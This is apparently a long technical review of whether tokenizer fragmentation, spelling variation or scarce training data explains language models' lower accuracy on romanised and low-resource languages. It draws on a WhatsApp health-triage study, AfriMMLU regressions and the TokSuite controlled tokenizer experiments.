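A model's explanation is imperfect evidence of how it interpreted the message when it chose the label. The paper's prompts require the label before the explanation, so a model may work out a difficult message only after it has produced the label. The surgery example avoids this problem because the reasoning came before the label, but one example can't show how often that happens.

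The models also disagreed with one another more often on romanised messages. In the first version, the five best models all chose the same label for 60.4 percent of native-script messages and 52.2 percent of romanised ones. This is consistent with romanised messages falling near the border between two labels more often, although the models would also disagree more if the romanised messages were vaguer.

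### Converting messages back to native script

If romanisation causes the errors, converting the messages to native script should remove them. Khullar and colleagues did this and had the models classify the messages again. Qwen3-80B's score rose from 70.5 to 78.0, and GPT-4o's rose from 75.9 to 80.1.

The first version compares this with translation into English, with GPT-4o doing all the rewriting:

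| Input to the classifier | GPT-4o | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Native script, unchanged | 81.3 | 77.6 |
| Native script, translated into English | 81.4 | 78.1 |
| Romanised, unchanged | 75.3 | 73.0 |
| Romanised, translated into English | 77.5 | 76.0 |
| Romanised, converted to native script | 80.1 | 76.4 |

Converting messages to native script removed about four fifths of the gap for GPT-4o and three quarters for Llama 4. Translating them into English removed less, possibly because translation loses details. Translating native-script messages made almost no difference, so rewriting a message does not improve the score by itself.

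GPT-4o's result also limits how much tokenization can explain. To convert a romanised message, GPT-4o had to read the same tokens it had read when it misclassified the message, yet it recovered enough of the meaning to remove most of its own gap. The fragments therefore contained the necessary information in a form GPT-4o could use, although fragmentation could still make that information harder to use when the model has to choose a label immediately.

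### A remedy in two passes

Despite these gains, converting every romanised message before classification lowered GPT-4o's emergency recall, so the model missed more urgent cases.

One possible reason is that the model is instructed to choose "emergency" when it is unsure whether a message is an emergency or too vague, so a message may get the safer label partly because it is hard to read. Conversion replaces the message with tidy text, which removes that uncertainty even when the conversion is wrong.

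Wrong guesses are likely in short messages with improvised spelling. One user wrote "Baby ko goindice, Hogya" to report that a baby had jaundice, which is an emergency symptom under the instructions. If the converter doesn't recognise "goindice", the converted message won't mention the symptom. Kumar and colleagues found that models restoring native script need the rest of the sentence to choose between possible words, and many of these messages contain little besides the unclear word.

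Khullar and colleagues propose classifying messages in two passes instead of converting every message at the start. The effect on emergency recall depends on which messages go through the second pass. If a service converts and reclassifies only messages first labelled "insufficient information", no message can lose an "emergency" label. Emergency recall then can't fall, and it rises whenever the second pass correctly labels one of these messages an emergency. Most messages would also need only one call to the model. However, this approach can't correct an emergency that the first pass labelled a non-emergency.

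### The estimate of two million errors

The paper estimates that the script gap could cause nearly 2 million additional errors at the partner organisation. The calculation multiplies the 41 million people its programmes have reached by the 56 percent of messages that are romanised and by an average penalty of 8.6 percent:

$$41{,}000{,}000 \times 0.56 \times 0.086 \approx 1{,}970{,}000$$

The calculation makes the doubtful assumption that each of the 41 million people sent exactly one message. That figure counts everyone the organisation has reached in nine states since 2014, and many of them may never have sent a message. The researchers drew their sample from a collection of about 133,000 conversations. Applying the same percentages to those conversations would give about 6,400 additional errors.

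The 56 percent comes from a sample designed to cover all the languages and a range of message lengths, so it may not match the share among all users. If Hindi is more common among users than in the sample, the romanised share would probably be higher, but the average penalty would be lower.

The 8.6-point penalty is a difference in F1, so it doesn't mean that 8.6 percent more messages get the wrong label. It is also higher than the 1 to 8 points reported for the leading models, which a health service would be more likely to choose. With the other assumptions unchanged, a penalty of 1 to 8 percent gives 230,000 to 1.8 million errors. The 5.4-point gap from the parallel set, where content can't distort the comparison, gives 1.2 million.

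Even a correct total would be a poor measure of harm, because it counts an unnecessary follow-up question the same as a missed emergency. A better estimate would use the service's annual number of messages and report the extra missed emergencies separately.

### Fragmentation as an explanation

Khullar and colleagues don't report how many tokens the messages took in either script. But Arimbur and colleagues counted tokens for the same text in both scripts, using the tokenizers of two of the tested models. The next table shows those counts beside the script gaps from the first version of the triage study. A token ratio below 1 means the romanised text took fewer tokens.

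| Language | Token ratio, GPT-4o | Gap, GPT-4o | Token ratio, DeepSeek-V3 | Gap, DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 1.08 | 2.5 | 0.68 | 3.4 |
| Kannada | 0.95 | 6.7 | 0.58 | 23.8 |
| Punjabi | 0.70 | 13.4 | 0.45 | 14.0 |
| Telugu | 0.90 | 13.8 | 0.54 | 12.9 |
| Marathi | 0.97 | 16.1 | 0.64 | 16.4 |

Longer token sequences do not appear to cause the errors on romanised messages. Hindi has the highest ratio of romanised to native-script tokens with both tokenizers, but the smallest performance gap between the two scripts. DeepSeek-V3 lost 23.8 points on Kannada even though the romanised text took about 40 percent fewer tokens. These token counts come from Wikipedia text, and WhatsApp spellings such as "lgega" may split into more tokens. But they would have to take far more for romanised Kannada to need more tokens than native script with DeepSeek-V3.

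The Qwen3 results are even stronger evidence that a model can classify native-script messages well despite heavy fragmentation. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) reports that the tokenizer of Qwen3-8B cuts Kannada, Marathi, Nepali and Telugu almost into single characters. Qwen3-80B, from the same model family, very probably cuts them the same way. In the first version of the triage study, it scored 83.7 on Kannada in native script, 82.4 on English and only 57.3 on romanised Kannada.

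The first version offers one other result that seems to support fragmentation. It measured how uncertain two models were about each next token and found more uncertainty on romanised text:

| Script | GPT-OSS-20B, bits per token | Qwen2.5-14B, bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| Native | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Romanised | 5.6 | 4.6 |

Both models' figures are lower for Indian languages in native script than for English, probably because the tokenizers split native-script text more heavily and not because the models are more certain. Heavier splitting lowers any average per token, as with the Sinhala perplexities. With Qwen2.5's tokenizer, romanised text in the five Indian languages takes 0.28 to 0.43 times as many tokens as native-script text. Multiplying the romanised figure of 4.6 bits by those ratios gives 1.3 to 2.0 bits, compared with 1.7 for native script, so most of the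 difference between the scripts disappears.

For GPT-OSS-20B, which uses a version of GPT-4o's tokenizer, the ratios are 0.70 to 1.08, and the corrected figures are 3.9 to 6.0 bits, compared with 3.6. Romanised text therefore does seem harder for this model to predict, but inconsistent spelling or a lack of training data could also cause that.

### Where the cuts fall

Tokenization might affect a model through where it cuts words as well as through how many tokens it produces. To test this, Ghosh and Jyothi took questions in 27 languages and cut the text at random, in ways the tokenizer would not normally choose. Average scores fell by 23.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, 11.4 percent for Qwen3-8B and 9.9 percent for Gemma-3-12B. On a set of science questions, most of the loss remained even when the new cuts produced almost the same number of tokens as the usual ones.

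English is less sensitive to how it is split into tokens. In Zheng, Liu and Ahia (2025), *Broken Tokens?*, models trained to follow instructions kept up to 93.4 percent of their performance when English text was split at random, and 90.8 percent when every character was its own token.

These experiments show that token boundaries can cause errors, but not that they caused the errors in the triage study. The random cuts were not in the models' training text. But a romanised word gets the same tokens whenever it has the same spelling and position, so a model can learn them if the word is common enough in its training text.

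### Inconsistent spelling and scarce training data

*Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (2025) shows that the lack of a standard spelling in Latin letters affects even the simpler task of identifying a text's language. Software learned that task better from artificial examples with natural spelling variation than from training data that included real romanised text, so spelling variation could plausibly matter for classifying messages too.

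The tokenizer can also turn a small difference in spelling into a large difference in input. This happens, for example, if "kab" and "kb" have no token in common, even if neither spelling takes many tokens.

A third possible cause is the amount of romanised text in a model's training data. This would explain why Hindi does best, because romanised Hindi is much more common online than romanised Kannada or Telugu. Newer models show a similar pattern when they write. In *The Invisible Gap*, Sharma, Meesala and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, translate 142 English conversations into romanised Hindi, Telugu and Kannada. All four got their highest automatic similarity scores in Hindi. Native speakers also rated the Hindi highest, at 9.4 out of 12 compared with about 7 for the other two. However, each language had only one rater, and the researchers had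 deliberately included many suspected failures in the rated sample.

*Sarvam-M*, Sarvam AI's report on adapting Mistral Small to ten Indian languages, provides more direct evidence. Half of the Indian-language prompts were in native script, a quarter were romanised and a quarter mixed in English. The company also trained the model on romanised school mathematics problems. The table shows the share of correct answers on Indian-language versions of two tests.

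| Test | Script | Mistral Small | Sarvam-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | native | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| School mathematics | romanised | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| General knowledge | native | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| General knowledge | romanised | 0.49 | 0.66 |

The script gap in mathematics fell from 38 points to 10. Arimbur and colleagues found that Sarvam-M still produces exactly the same token counts as Mistral's tokenizer, so better tokenization can't explain the improvement. Training probably explains much of it, although Sarvam-M also wrote out its reasoning before answering, which may have helped. In general knowledge, scores improved in both scripts but the gap fell only from 15 points to 13, so extra training does not close every script gap. In the first version of the triage study, Sarvam AI's model also scored lower on romanised messages than on native-script ones.

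### Evidence that fits all three explanations

Romanised messages that mixed in English scored 80.3 on average in the first version of the triage study, compared with 70.4 for those that did not. Any of the three causes could explain this difference, because English words usually have a single token, a standard spelling and plenty of training examples. Messages containing English may also be clearer for other reasons, such as writers using English for medical terms.

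The effect of romanisation also depends on the task, and a model isn't always less accurate on Latin letters than on native script. *IndicDBBench* (2026) tests whether models can turn questions into database queries. In a group of four additional models, three lost less accuracy on romanised Hindi mixed with English than on the average of five Indian languages in native script. For the fourth, the two losses were within 0.6 points of each other.

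Converting messages to native script is limited as evidence in the same way, because it changes the tokens, standardises the spelling and puts the text in a form the model has seen more often, all at once. Standardising the spelling while keeping Latin letters would test the effect of spelling more directly. Researchers could test the effect of fragmentation by leaving each romanised message unchanged and comparing models that differ only in their tokenizer.

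## Whether token counts predict accuracy

The triage study compared two scripts within the same languages. Other researchers compare different languages, and they usually find that a model scores lower on languages where its tokenizer uses more tokens per word. But those languages also tend to have little training text, so the correlation alone can't show that the extra tokens cause the errors. When researchers hold the language or the training text fixed, the relationship is much less regular.

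### Sixteen African languages

In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on AfriMMLU, a set of 9,000 multiple-choice questions that professionals translated into 16 African languages. The questions cover elementary mathematics, global facts, geography, microeconomics and international law. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25 percent. On average, the models scored 30 points lower in the African languages than in English.

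For ten of the models, the researchers fitted a straight line in each subject, with one data point per language:

$$\text{accuracy} = a + b \times \text{fertility}$$

A negative slope $b$ means accuracy falls as tokens per word rise. All 50 slopes were negative, 24 were statistically significant, and 12 remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The table shows microeconomics, which had the steepest slopes on average. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in accuracy that the line accounts for.

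| Model | Average score, African languages | Slope, microeconomics | $R^2$ | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 67.1 | −0.088 | 0.09 | no |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62.3 | −0.129 | 0.20 | no |
| GPT-4o | 62.2 | −0.150 | 0.17 | no |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54.0 | −0.157 | 0.40 | yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 51.1 | −0.185 | 0.48 | yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.6 | −0.096 | 0.26 | no |
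| Qwen 2.5 32B | 39.0 | −0.154 | 0.40 | yes |
| Phi-4 | 37.0 | −0.184 | 0.45 | yes |
| Pixtral 12B | 33.0 | −0.105 | 0.40 | yes |
| Aya 23 35B | 23.5 | −0.105 | 0.34 | no |

The slope for Llama means that each additional token per word is associated with a score 18.5 points lower. In global facts, the average slope was only −0.036, and none of the ten results remained significant after the correction.

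The 50 negative slopes are weaker evidence than 50 independent results would be, because the ten models answered the same questions in the same languages, and most tokenizers split the same languages heavily. Ten of the 12 results that survived the correction come from the four models with the lowest average scores on African languages. Stronger models could be better at handling fragmented text, or the weaker ones could have learned little from the languages with the least text.

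The highest $R^2$, 0.52, is for Aya in elementary mathematics, even though Aya's average accuracy there in the African languages was 25.8 percent. That is barely better than guessing, which leaves little accuracy for fertility to reduce. An extra data point may explain the strong correlation. The published t-values and correlations are consistent with 17 points per line, although the paper describes 16 languages. If the seventeenth is English, which has low fertility and high scores, it would make the lines steeper.

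The fertility figures are also doubtful for at least one language, Amharic. Lundin and colleagues report 2.6 tokens per word for Zulu and place Amharic in the middle of their range, but *The African Language Tax* found 3.0 to 11.9 tokens per Amharic word with the tokenizers of several major models. With so few data points, moving one language that far could change a slope considerably.

The two DeepSeek models offer a better comparison than the regressions. Both come from the same base model, but R1 reasons before it answers. It scored 13 points higher than V3 in the African languages and less than 2 points higher in English. R1's gap to English was therefore about a third smaller than V3's, although the two models split text the same way.

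### How training data alone can produce the correlation

Lundin and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't separate the effects of fragmentation from those of a shortage of training text. A hypothetical example shows how strong a correlation between token counts and accuracy the shortage alone could produce.

Suppose a model's accuracy in five invented languages depends only on how much text it has seen in each, rising 10 points with every tenfold increase. The tokenizer learned its merges from the same text, so fertility tends to fall as the amount of text grows, though differences in spelling cause some variation.

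| Invented language | Training text (million words) | Tokens per word | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3.2 | 30% |
| B | 10 | 3.4 | 40% |
| C | 100 | 2.5 | 50% |
| D | 1,000 | 1.8 | 60% |
| E | 10,000 | 1.6 | 70% |

The correlation between the last two columns is −0.94. The slope is −0.185, as steep as Llama's in microeconomics, even though fertility did not affect the accuracy figures. A new tokenizer that used 1.6 tokens per word for every language would reduce the computation needed to process language A, but accuracy in that language would stay at 30 percent.

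A researcher could expose this by adding the amount of training text in each language to the regression. In the invented data, the effect of fertility would then drop to exactly zero. Doing this for real models is difficult because developers seldom publish those amounts.

### Word endings and translated questions

*Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* trained about 7,000 monolingual tokenizers across 97 languages and found that token premiums still varied widely when the amount of text, its content and the vocabulary size were the same. Fertility must therefore depend on properties of the languages themselves as well as on how scarce their text is.

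One such property is morphology, the way a language builds words from parts. Rich morphology raises fertility, as in Zulu and Finnish, and also spreads the training text over more word forms, so each form appears less often.

*The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (Shani, Reif and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on whether some languages are inherently harder to model. It describes a 2018 study of 21 languages in which models did worse on languages with richer morphology. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers reduced words to their dictionary forms. Later studies found that morphology was a much weaker predictor of performance once they controlled for tokenization or the amount of text.

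Shani and colleagues conclude that gaps between languages come mostly from design choices and not from the languages themselves. Those choices include tokenization, but also how computers encode each script and how much text developers collect, so the conclusion doesn't isolate tokenization's effect. If researchers adjust several of these together and a gap shrinks, they can't tell from that result which adjustment mattered.

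Translation can lower scores too. A mistranslated question is harder for every model, whatever its tokenizer, and translators probably make more mistakes when a language has no settled terms for a subject such as microeconomics. AfriMMLU's translations went through quality checks, which reduces these errors but can't supply missing terms.

### Failed merges

Some strong correlations in this field involve only the tokenizer, not model accuracy. *The Tokenizer Tax*, a July 2026 study of Indian languages, reports a correlation of 0.89 between failed merges and token inflation, which is unsurprising because every failed merge leaves an extra token. Reductions in token inflation don't measure accuracy either. The study found that multilingual tokenizers removed 73 percent of the inflation, and Arimbur and colleagues measured a similar drop for Marathi, from 5.04 times the English count with GPT-4's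 tokenizer to 1.82 times with GPT-4o's.

*Efficiency Measured in English* (2026) gives an extreme example from Odia, a language of eastern India, where 93.6 percent of the tokens read by TinyLlama, a small open model, are fragments with no meaning as words or parts of words. The usual check for a failing tokenizer is to count "unknown" markers. TinyLlama's tokenizer never produces one because it falls back on single bytes, so this check gives a failure rate of 0.0 percent. A developer who sees only a low benchmark score in Odia would not know that the tokenizer has almost no vocabulary for the script.

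### English and Bengali with the same questions

A low score may also mean that a model gave the right answer in the wrong form. In *Script Fragmentation and Format*, Bhowmik, Islam and colleagues (2025) tested ten open models on eight question sets in English and Bengali. They scored every reply first by exact match, which accepted only replies that began with the expected answer in the prescribed form. They also used a language model to judge whether each reply gave the right answer in any form.

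Averaged over all models, the two methods agree. English leads by 0.180 on exact match and by 0.169 according to the judge, on a scale from 0 to 1. For individual models they can differ widely:

| Model | Gap, exact match | Gap, judge | Wrong format, English | Wrong format, Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.336 | 0.304 | 1.7% | 6.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.281 | 0.173 | 2.0% | 19.0% |
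| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.133 | 0.095 | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | −0.179 | 0.057 | 49.4% | 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.295 | 0.089 | 0.9% | 24.7% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.196 | 0.125 | 2.5% | 6.6% |

On exact match, Qwen2.5 72B seems to lose almost a third of a point in Bengali, but most of that loss comes from formatting. DeepSeek-R1 appears to do better in Bengali than in English because it often reasons before answering, and it did so more often in English. The same problem may affect AfriMMLU, where the prompt also required a fixed reply format. Aya's average of 23.5 percent across African languages is below chance, which suggests that some of its replies weren't counted as answers.

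The first four models in the table share Llama 3's tokenizer, which uses 7.9 tokens per Bengali word. Their gaps according to the judge range from 0.057 to 0.304, so the same fragmentation can accompany a large or small loss. Mistral Small's tokenizer uses about half as many tokens per Bengali word (4.0), yet the model's gap is larger than that of Llama 3.1 70B. Mistral Small is the smaller model, and the gap shrank with size in every family tested.

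Across all 90 combinations of model and test, the correlation between fertility and the judge's score was −0.23, which corresponds to about 5 percent of the variation. Bhowmik and colleagues do not attribute even this small correlation to tokenization. The ten models share only four vocabularies, so the data contain far fewer than 90 independent fertility values.

The judge rejected many correct answers on one English test, HellaSwag, and leaving that test out raises the average gap to 0.192. Llama 3.1 8B's gap would be 0.239 without the mathematics test, on which its English score was implausibly low. GPT-4o-mini translated all the questions, and nobody checked the translations one by one, so part of the remaining gap may come from translation errors.

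### Easy and hard inputs in English

Comparing inputs within one language removes the differences between languages. Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025) did this for English in *Broken Words, Broken Performance*, using four models and seven tasks, including classification, mathematics and writing code. They scored how badly the tokenizer split each input and tested whether the inputs a model got wrong had a higher average score than those it got right.

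The measure that worked best gives each split word $w$, with tokens $t_1$ to $t_k$, a penalty of

$$\text{penalty}(w) = \frac{c}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl(1 - P(t_i)\bigr)$$

Here $P(t_i)$ is the probability the model assigns to the token given the preceding text. The factor $c$ is 2 for common nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and 1 for other words. Single-token words have no penalty. "Antibiotics" gets a lower penalty in a sentence that has already mentioned bacteria, because the model assigns higher probabilities to the word's tokens.

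When Pawar and colleagues averaged the three worst penalties in each input, inputs that led to wrong answers had a significantly higher average in 17 of the 28 combinations of task and model. Chance would produce one or two. Counting the tokens or the split words gave a significant result in 12 of the 28.

These results are consistent with fragmentation causing errors, but they have other explanations. The penalty is high when a model gives a word low probability, and a text full of improbable words would be hard with any tokenizer. On school mathematics problems, wrong answers were associated with higher token counts in all four models, while their association with the penalty was significant in only one. But longer problems have more steps, so they would be harder however the tokenizer split them.

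On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the inputs the Llama model got right had more split words than those it got wrong. Pawar and colleagues describe bad tokenization as "a weak cause" of errors, and one of many.

In another of their examples, Phi-3.5 wrongly said that a sentence about ostriches putting their heads into the sand didn't imply that they "bury" them there. Replacing "bury", which the tokenizer splits in two, with "hide", a single token, corrected the answer. But "hide" also has a different meaning, so the example doesn't show that the split caused the mistake.

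### Twelve tokenizers for Latin

A strong correlation between fertility and accuracy within one language can be misleading. *LAMB* (McCarthy, 2026) compared 15 models, which used 12 different tokenizers, on Latin texts. The correlation between fertility and score was −0.94 for labelling parts of speech and −0.80 for finding names. The table shows eight of the models, with name-finding scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

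| Model | Trained for | Tokens per word | Score, finding names |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBERTa | Latin | 1.22 | 76.4 |
| PhilBERTa | Latin | 1.30 | 76.8 |
| LatinBERT | Latin | 1.33 | 82.6 |
| CommaLat | Latin | 1.43 | 78.0 |
| LAMB | Latin | 1.61 | 84.2 |
| XLM-R-large | many languages | 1.76 | 73.0 |
| BERT-base-cased | English | 2.47 | 66.7 |
| ModernBERT-large | English | 2.19 | 64.2 |

The models trained mainly on English split Latin words the most and are the least accurate, but their training data also contained little Latin. Among the five Latin models, however, more tokens go with higher accuracy (a correlation of about +0.74). Five models are too few to conclude that more tokens help, but they do show that the strong overall correlation comes largely from the difference between the Latin models and the mainly English ones.

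LAMB has the highest fertility of the five and still came first on 16 of 17 subtasks. It was trained on more than 74 billion tokens of Latin, using a tokenizer that other researchers had built on different text. McCarthy suggests that high fertility is a "canary", a warning that a text differs from the model's training data, and may not itself cause problems.

### Experiments that train new models

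Researchers can avoid most of these difficulties by training models themselves and choosing the text and tokenizer. Pant and colleagues summarise the earlier experiments of this kind, which disagree. Rust and colleagues found in work published in 2021 that, for models that analyse text instead of generating it, a tokenizer made for one language could matter about as much as the amount of training text. Three studies from 2024 then reached different conclusions about compression, the amount of text that a token covers on average:

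| Study | Finding |
|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | Fertility and token premium did not always predict a model's scores |
| Goldman and colleagues | Better compression went with better scores, especially for small models and for generating text |
| Schmidt and colleagues | A tokenizer designed to use as few tokens as possible did not produce better models |

Part of the disagreement may come from the languages studied. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* points out that Schmidt and colleagues worked only in English. English words seldom break into many pieces, so a tokenizer that saves a few more tokens may do little to improve a model. In Odia or Amharic, a tokenizer that turns single bytes into whole words could still help.

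*Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) suggests another explanation. It found that performance improves with compression up to a point and then declines, and that longer training favours lower compression. If so, experiments that start on opposite sides of the best compression level could report opposite effects of the same change. The paper also questions the earlier multilingual results. The tokenizers in those studies compressed a language well if their training text contained a lot of it, so compression may have been a proxy for the amount of text, as in the invented example.

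*No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) tested 29 measures of tokenizers, not only compression, and found that no single one reliably predicted performance. Its experiments covered several languages and varied the tokenizer type and vocabulary size while keeping the rest of the model's design the same. *Writing-System-Level Tokenizer Adaptation for Byte-Level BPE* (2026), which modifies existing tokenizers, presents lower fertility as a gain in speed and space and doesn't claim that it improves answers. Pant and colleagues' experiment gives a reason for that caution, since the model with the lowest fertility on romanised Nepali had the lowest scores.

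Fragmentation could still harm a model indirectly, through its training. Shani and colleagues explain that if developers give two languages the same number of training tokens, the model is trained on less content in the more fragmented one. It would then perform worse in that language, even if it could process fragmented words without difficulty. The results for the small Nepali models in *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* fit this explanation. With the same number of training tokens, the model with the repaired tokenizer was trained on more text and predicted Nepali better.

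If fragmentation lowers accuracy indirectly, by reducing the amount of content in the training data, a developer could keep the tokenizer and train on more text in the fragmented language, at a higher cost. More text may help less if the effect is direct, meaning the fragments themselves are harder for the model to process. The fourteen models in *TokSuite* differ only in their tokenizer, which helps to distinguish the two effects.

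## Fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizer

Altıntaş and colleagues built the TokSuite models to measure how a tokenizer affects a model when almost everything else stays the same. They tested the models on simple questions containing typing errors, romanised text and other alterations. All fourteen models did badly on romanised Chinese and Persian, and the choice of tokenizer mattered less than the romanisation.

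### One training recipe

Every model follows the design of Llama-3.2-1B and has about a billion weights, not counting the tables that store its vocabulary. The training data was 40 percent English and 15 percent each Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Persian, and every model received the documents in the same order.

A model starts training with random weights, and a different random start can lead to different results, so the researchers gave all fourteen models the same start. Because the vocabularies differ, they filled the vocabulary tables by combining the fourteen vocabularies into one list, drawing starting values for every entry, and copying to each model the values for its own tokens. A token that two models share therefore starts with the same values in both.

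The tokenizers come from existing models. The smallest, ByT5's, reads single bytes and has 259 entries, while the largest have about 256,000. A TokSuite model with GPT-4o's tokenizer is a small, newly trained model, so its scores don't show how well GPT-4o would perform.

The models also differ in size, because a larger vocabulary needs larger tables. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* reports that this alone raises the total from 1.3 billion weights to 2.3 billion. It also reports the fourteen models' results on ordinary benchmarks, where the best and worst averages were 4.5 points apart. Size can't explain all of that gap, since three models with vocabularies of about 256,000 entries each ranked far apart.

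The researchers also gave each model the same number of tokens, about 105 billion, rather than the same text. The ByT5 version therefore trained on only 100 GB of text, while the version with the tokenizer from XGLM, a multilingual model, trained on 477 GB. With equal text, the ByT5 version would have needed almost five times as many training steps as the XGLM version, and longer training improves a model regardless of its tokenizer.

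### Forty questions and their altered versions

The main test has 40 questions with four possible answers, such as "The capital of France is". Altıntaş and colleagues picked questions that more than 70 percent of the models answered correctly, because an alteration can only lower accuracy on questions a model got right before. Native speakers translated the questions into the other four languages, then wrote altered versions with changes real users make, such as spelling mistakes, dialect words and letters from the wrong keyboard. The full collection, which adds sets for mathematics and science, has 4,941 examples. The researchers count the option to which a model gives the highest probability, adjusted for length, as its answer.

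They report the relative accuracy drop:

$$\text{drop} = \frac{\text{accuracy on unaltered questions} - \text{accuracy on altered questions}}{\text{accuracy on unaltered questions}}$$

For example, the model with GPT-4o's tokenizer answered 30 of the 40 Persian questions correctly, an accuracy of 0.75. The paper reports a drop of 0.57 when the questions are in Latin letters. This would be consistent with 13 correct answers, an accuracy of 0.325, since (0.75 − 0.325) / 0.75 = 0.57. Guessing would get 10 right, for a drop of 0.67. A negative drop means the model did better on the altered questions.

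Scores fell by an average of 0.03 to 0.11, depending on the language, even when native speakers rephrased the questions in equivalent words. Small drops elsewhere may therefore have little to do with tokenization.

### Romanised text and the wrong keyboard

The next table shows six of the fourteen tokenizers. TokenMonster is an independent tokenizer with a vocabulary learned only from English. Tokens per word are averages over the five languages.

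| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Tokens per word | Drop, keyboards and romanisation | Drop, Persian in Latin letters | Drop, Chinese in Pinyin | Drop, all alterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 32,000 | 4.39 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| ByT5 | 259 | 5.79 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 200,000 | 1.73 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| mBERT | 110,000 | 1.54 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
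| Gemma-2 | 256,128 | 1.60 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Qwen-3 | 151,646 | 1.87 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Average of all 14 | | | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.24 |

Neither fertility nor vocabulary size explains these results. ByT5 and TokenMonster, the two tokenizers that cut words into the most pieces, have below-average drops, while mBERT, which cuts them into the fewest, has an average drop. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that fragmentation by itself makes a model unreliable.

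TokenMonster has the smallest drop for keyboards and romanisation, and its lead comes from tests where text was typed on another language's keyboard. For Turkish typed on an English keyboard, its drop was −0.04, against an average of 0.16. For Persian typed on an Arabic keyboard, which lacks several Persian letters, it was 0.25, against an average of 0.43. Gemma-2's tokenizer did better than TokenMonster on both Pinyin and Persian in Latin letters.

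On the fully romanised questions, most models were not far above guessing. After an average drop of 0.55, about 35 percent of the Persian answers were correct. The paper's tables give different accuracies for unaltered Chinese, but with either figure, between 30 and 37 percent of answers were correct after the drop for Pinyin. With about 40 questions, an accuracy of 35 percent has a standard error of 7.5 points, so the ranking of tokenizers on romanised text could easily change with another set of questions.

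Part of the Pinyin loss comes from ambiguity. The researchers left out the tone marks, as people do on an English keyboard, and without them "mai" can mean "buy" or "sell". When they put the marks back, the average drop shrank from 0.60 to 0.49, with smaller drops for thirteen of the models and no change for ByT5. This happened even though the marks probably add tokens, since letters with tone marks are rarer than plain ones and take more bytes. Running the syllables together without spaces, which changes where the tokenizer can cut, gave a drop of 0.53, no worse than with spaces. *What If Chinese Were Latinized?* looks at the same ambiguity in tokenizers trained on Pinyin without tones, with tone numbers and with tone marks.

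### Whether the amount of text explains the differences

Altıntaş and colleagues retrained four models on identical text to check that their results were not caused by training the models on the same number of tokens. One of the four uses the tokenizer of Comma, a model trained on openly licensed text.

| Tokenizer | Tokens needed for the same text | All alterations, equal tokens | All alterations, equal text | Keyboards and romanisation, equal tokens | Keyboards and romanisation, equal text |
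|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 170 billion | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.2 | 105 billion | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-2 | 100 billion | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-3 | 115 billion | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.31 |

The overall level hardly changed, which supports the researchers' view that training on less text is not what makes a model fragile. But the differences between tokenizers shrank, with the range on keyboards and romanisation falling from 0.08 to 0.02, and Comma lost its overall lead. Three runs of the Llama-3.2 version with different random starts gave drops of 0.24, 0.26 and 0.27, so chance alone can produce gaps of about 0.03. Thirteen of the fourteen tokenizers have an overall drop between 0.22 and 0.27, and this evidence can't distinguish most of them. TokenMonster's drop is clearly smaller, at 0.17. The check didn't include TokenMonster or ByT5,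 although those two models had been trained on the least text.

### Typing errors in five languages and in Japanese

TokSuite also covers noise, such as hitting a neighbouring key, typing letters in the wrong order and misplacing spaces. The average drop was 0.15 in English and 0.21 in the other languages. Altıntaş and colleagues attribute the drop to broken tokens. Llama-3.2's tokenizer splits the Turkish "gün sayısı" ("number of days") into gün·sayısı. If the space moves one letter to the right, "güns ayısı" becomes gü·ns·ay·ısı, which shares no tokens with the original.

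The comparison between English and the other languages isn't quite even, because the noise tests for Chinese include Pinyin without spaces. Comparing only typos that hit a neighbouring key is fairer. These caused a drop of 0.18 in English and Italian, 0.19 in Chinese, 0.24 in Turkish and 0.26 in Persian.

A typing error can do more damage in Japanese, because most people type it in Latin letters and software called an input method editor converts them into Japanese characters. Someone who means to type "sanka" (参加, "participation") but types "sanak" may get 三亜k, which means nothing. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026) imitated such mistakes in 384 multiple-choice questions. They altered about a tenth of the eligible characters or words in each question, left the answer options unchanged, and tested eleven models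 with 0.5 to 20 billion parameters.

| Error | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.609 |
| Two keys swapped | sanka → sanak | 0.562 |
| Wrong key | noseru → nosetu | 0.542 |
| Wrong word with the same sound | 参加 ("participation") → 酸化 ("oxidation") | 0.605 |
| English typed in Japanese mode | minecraft → みねcらft | 0.609 |
| Full-width letters | AI → ＡＩ | 0.610 |

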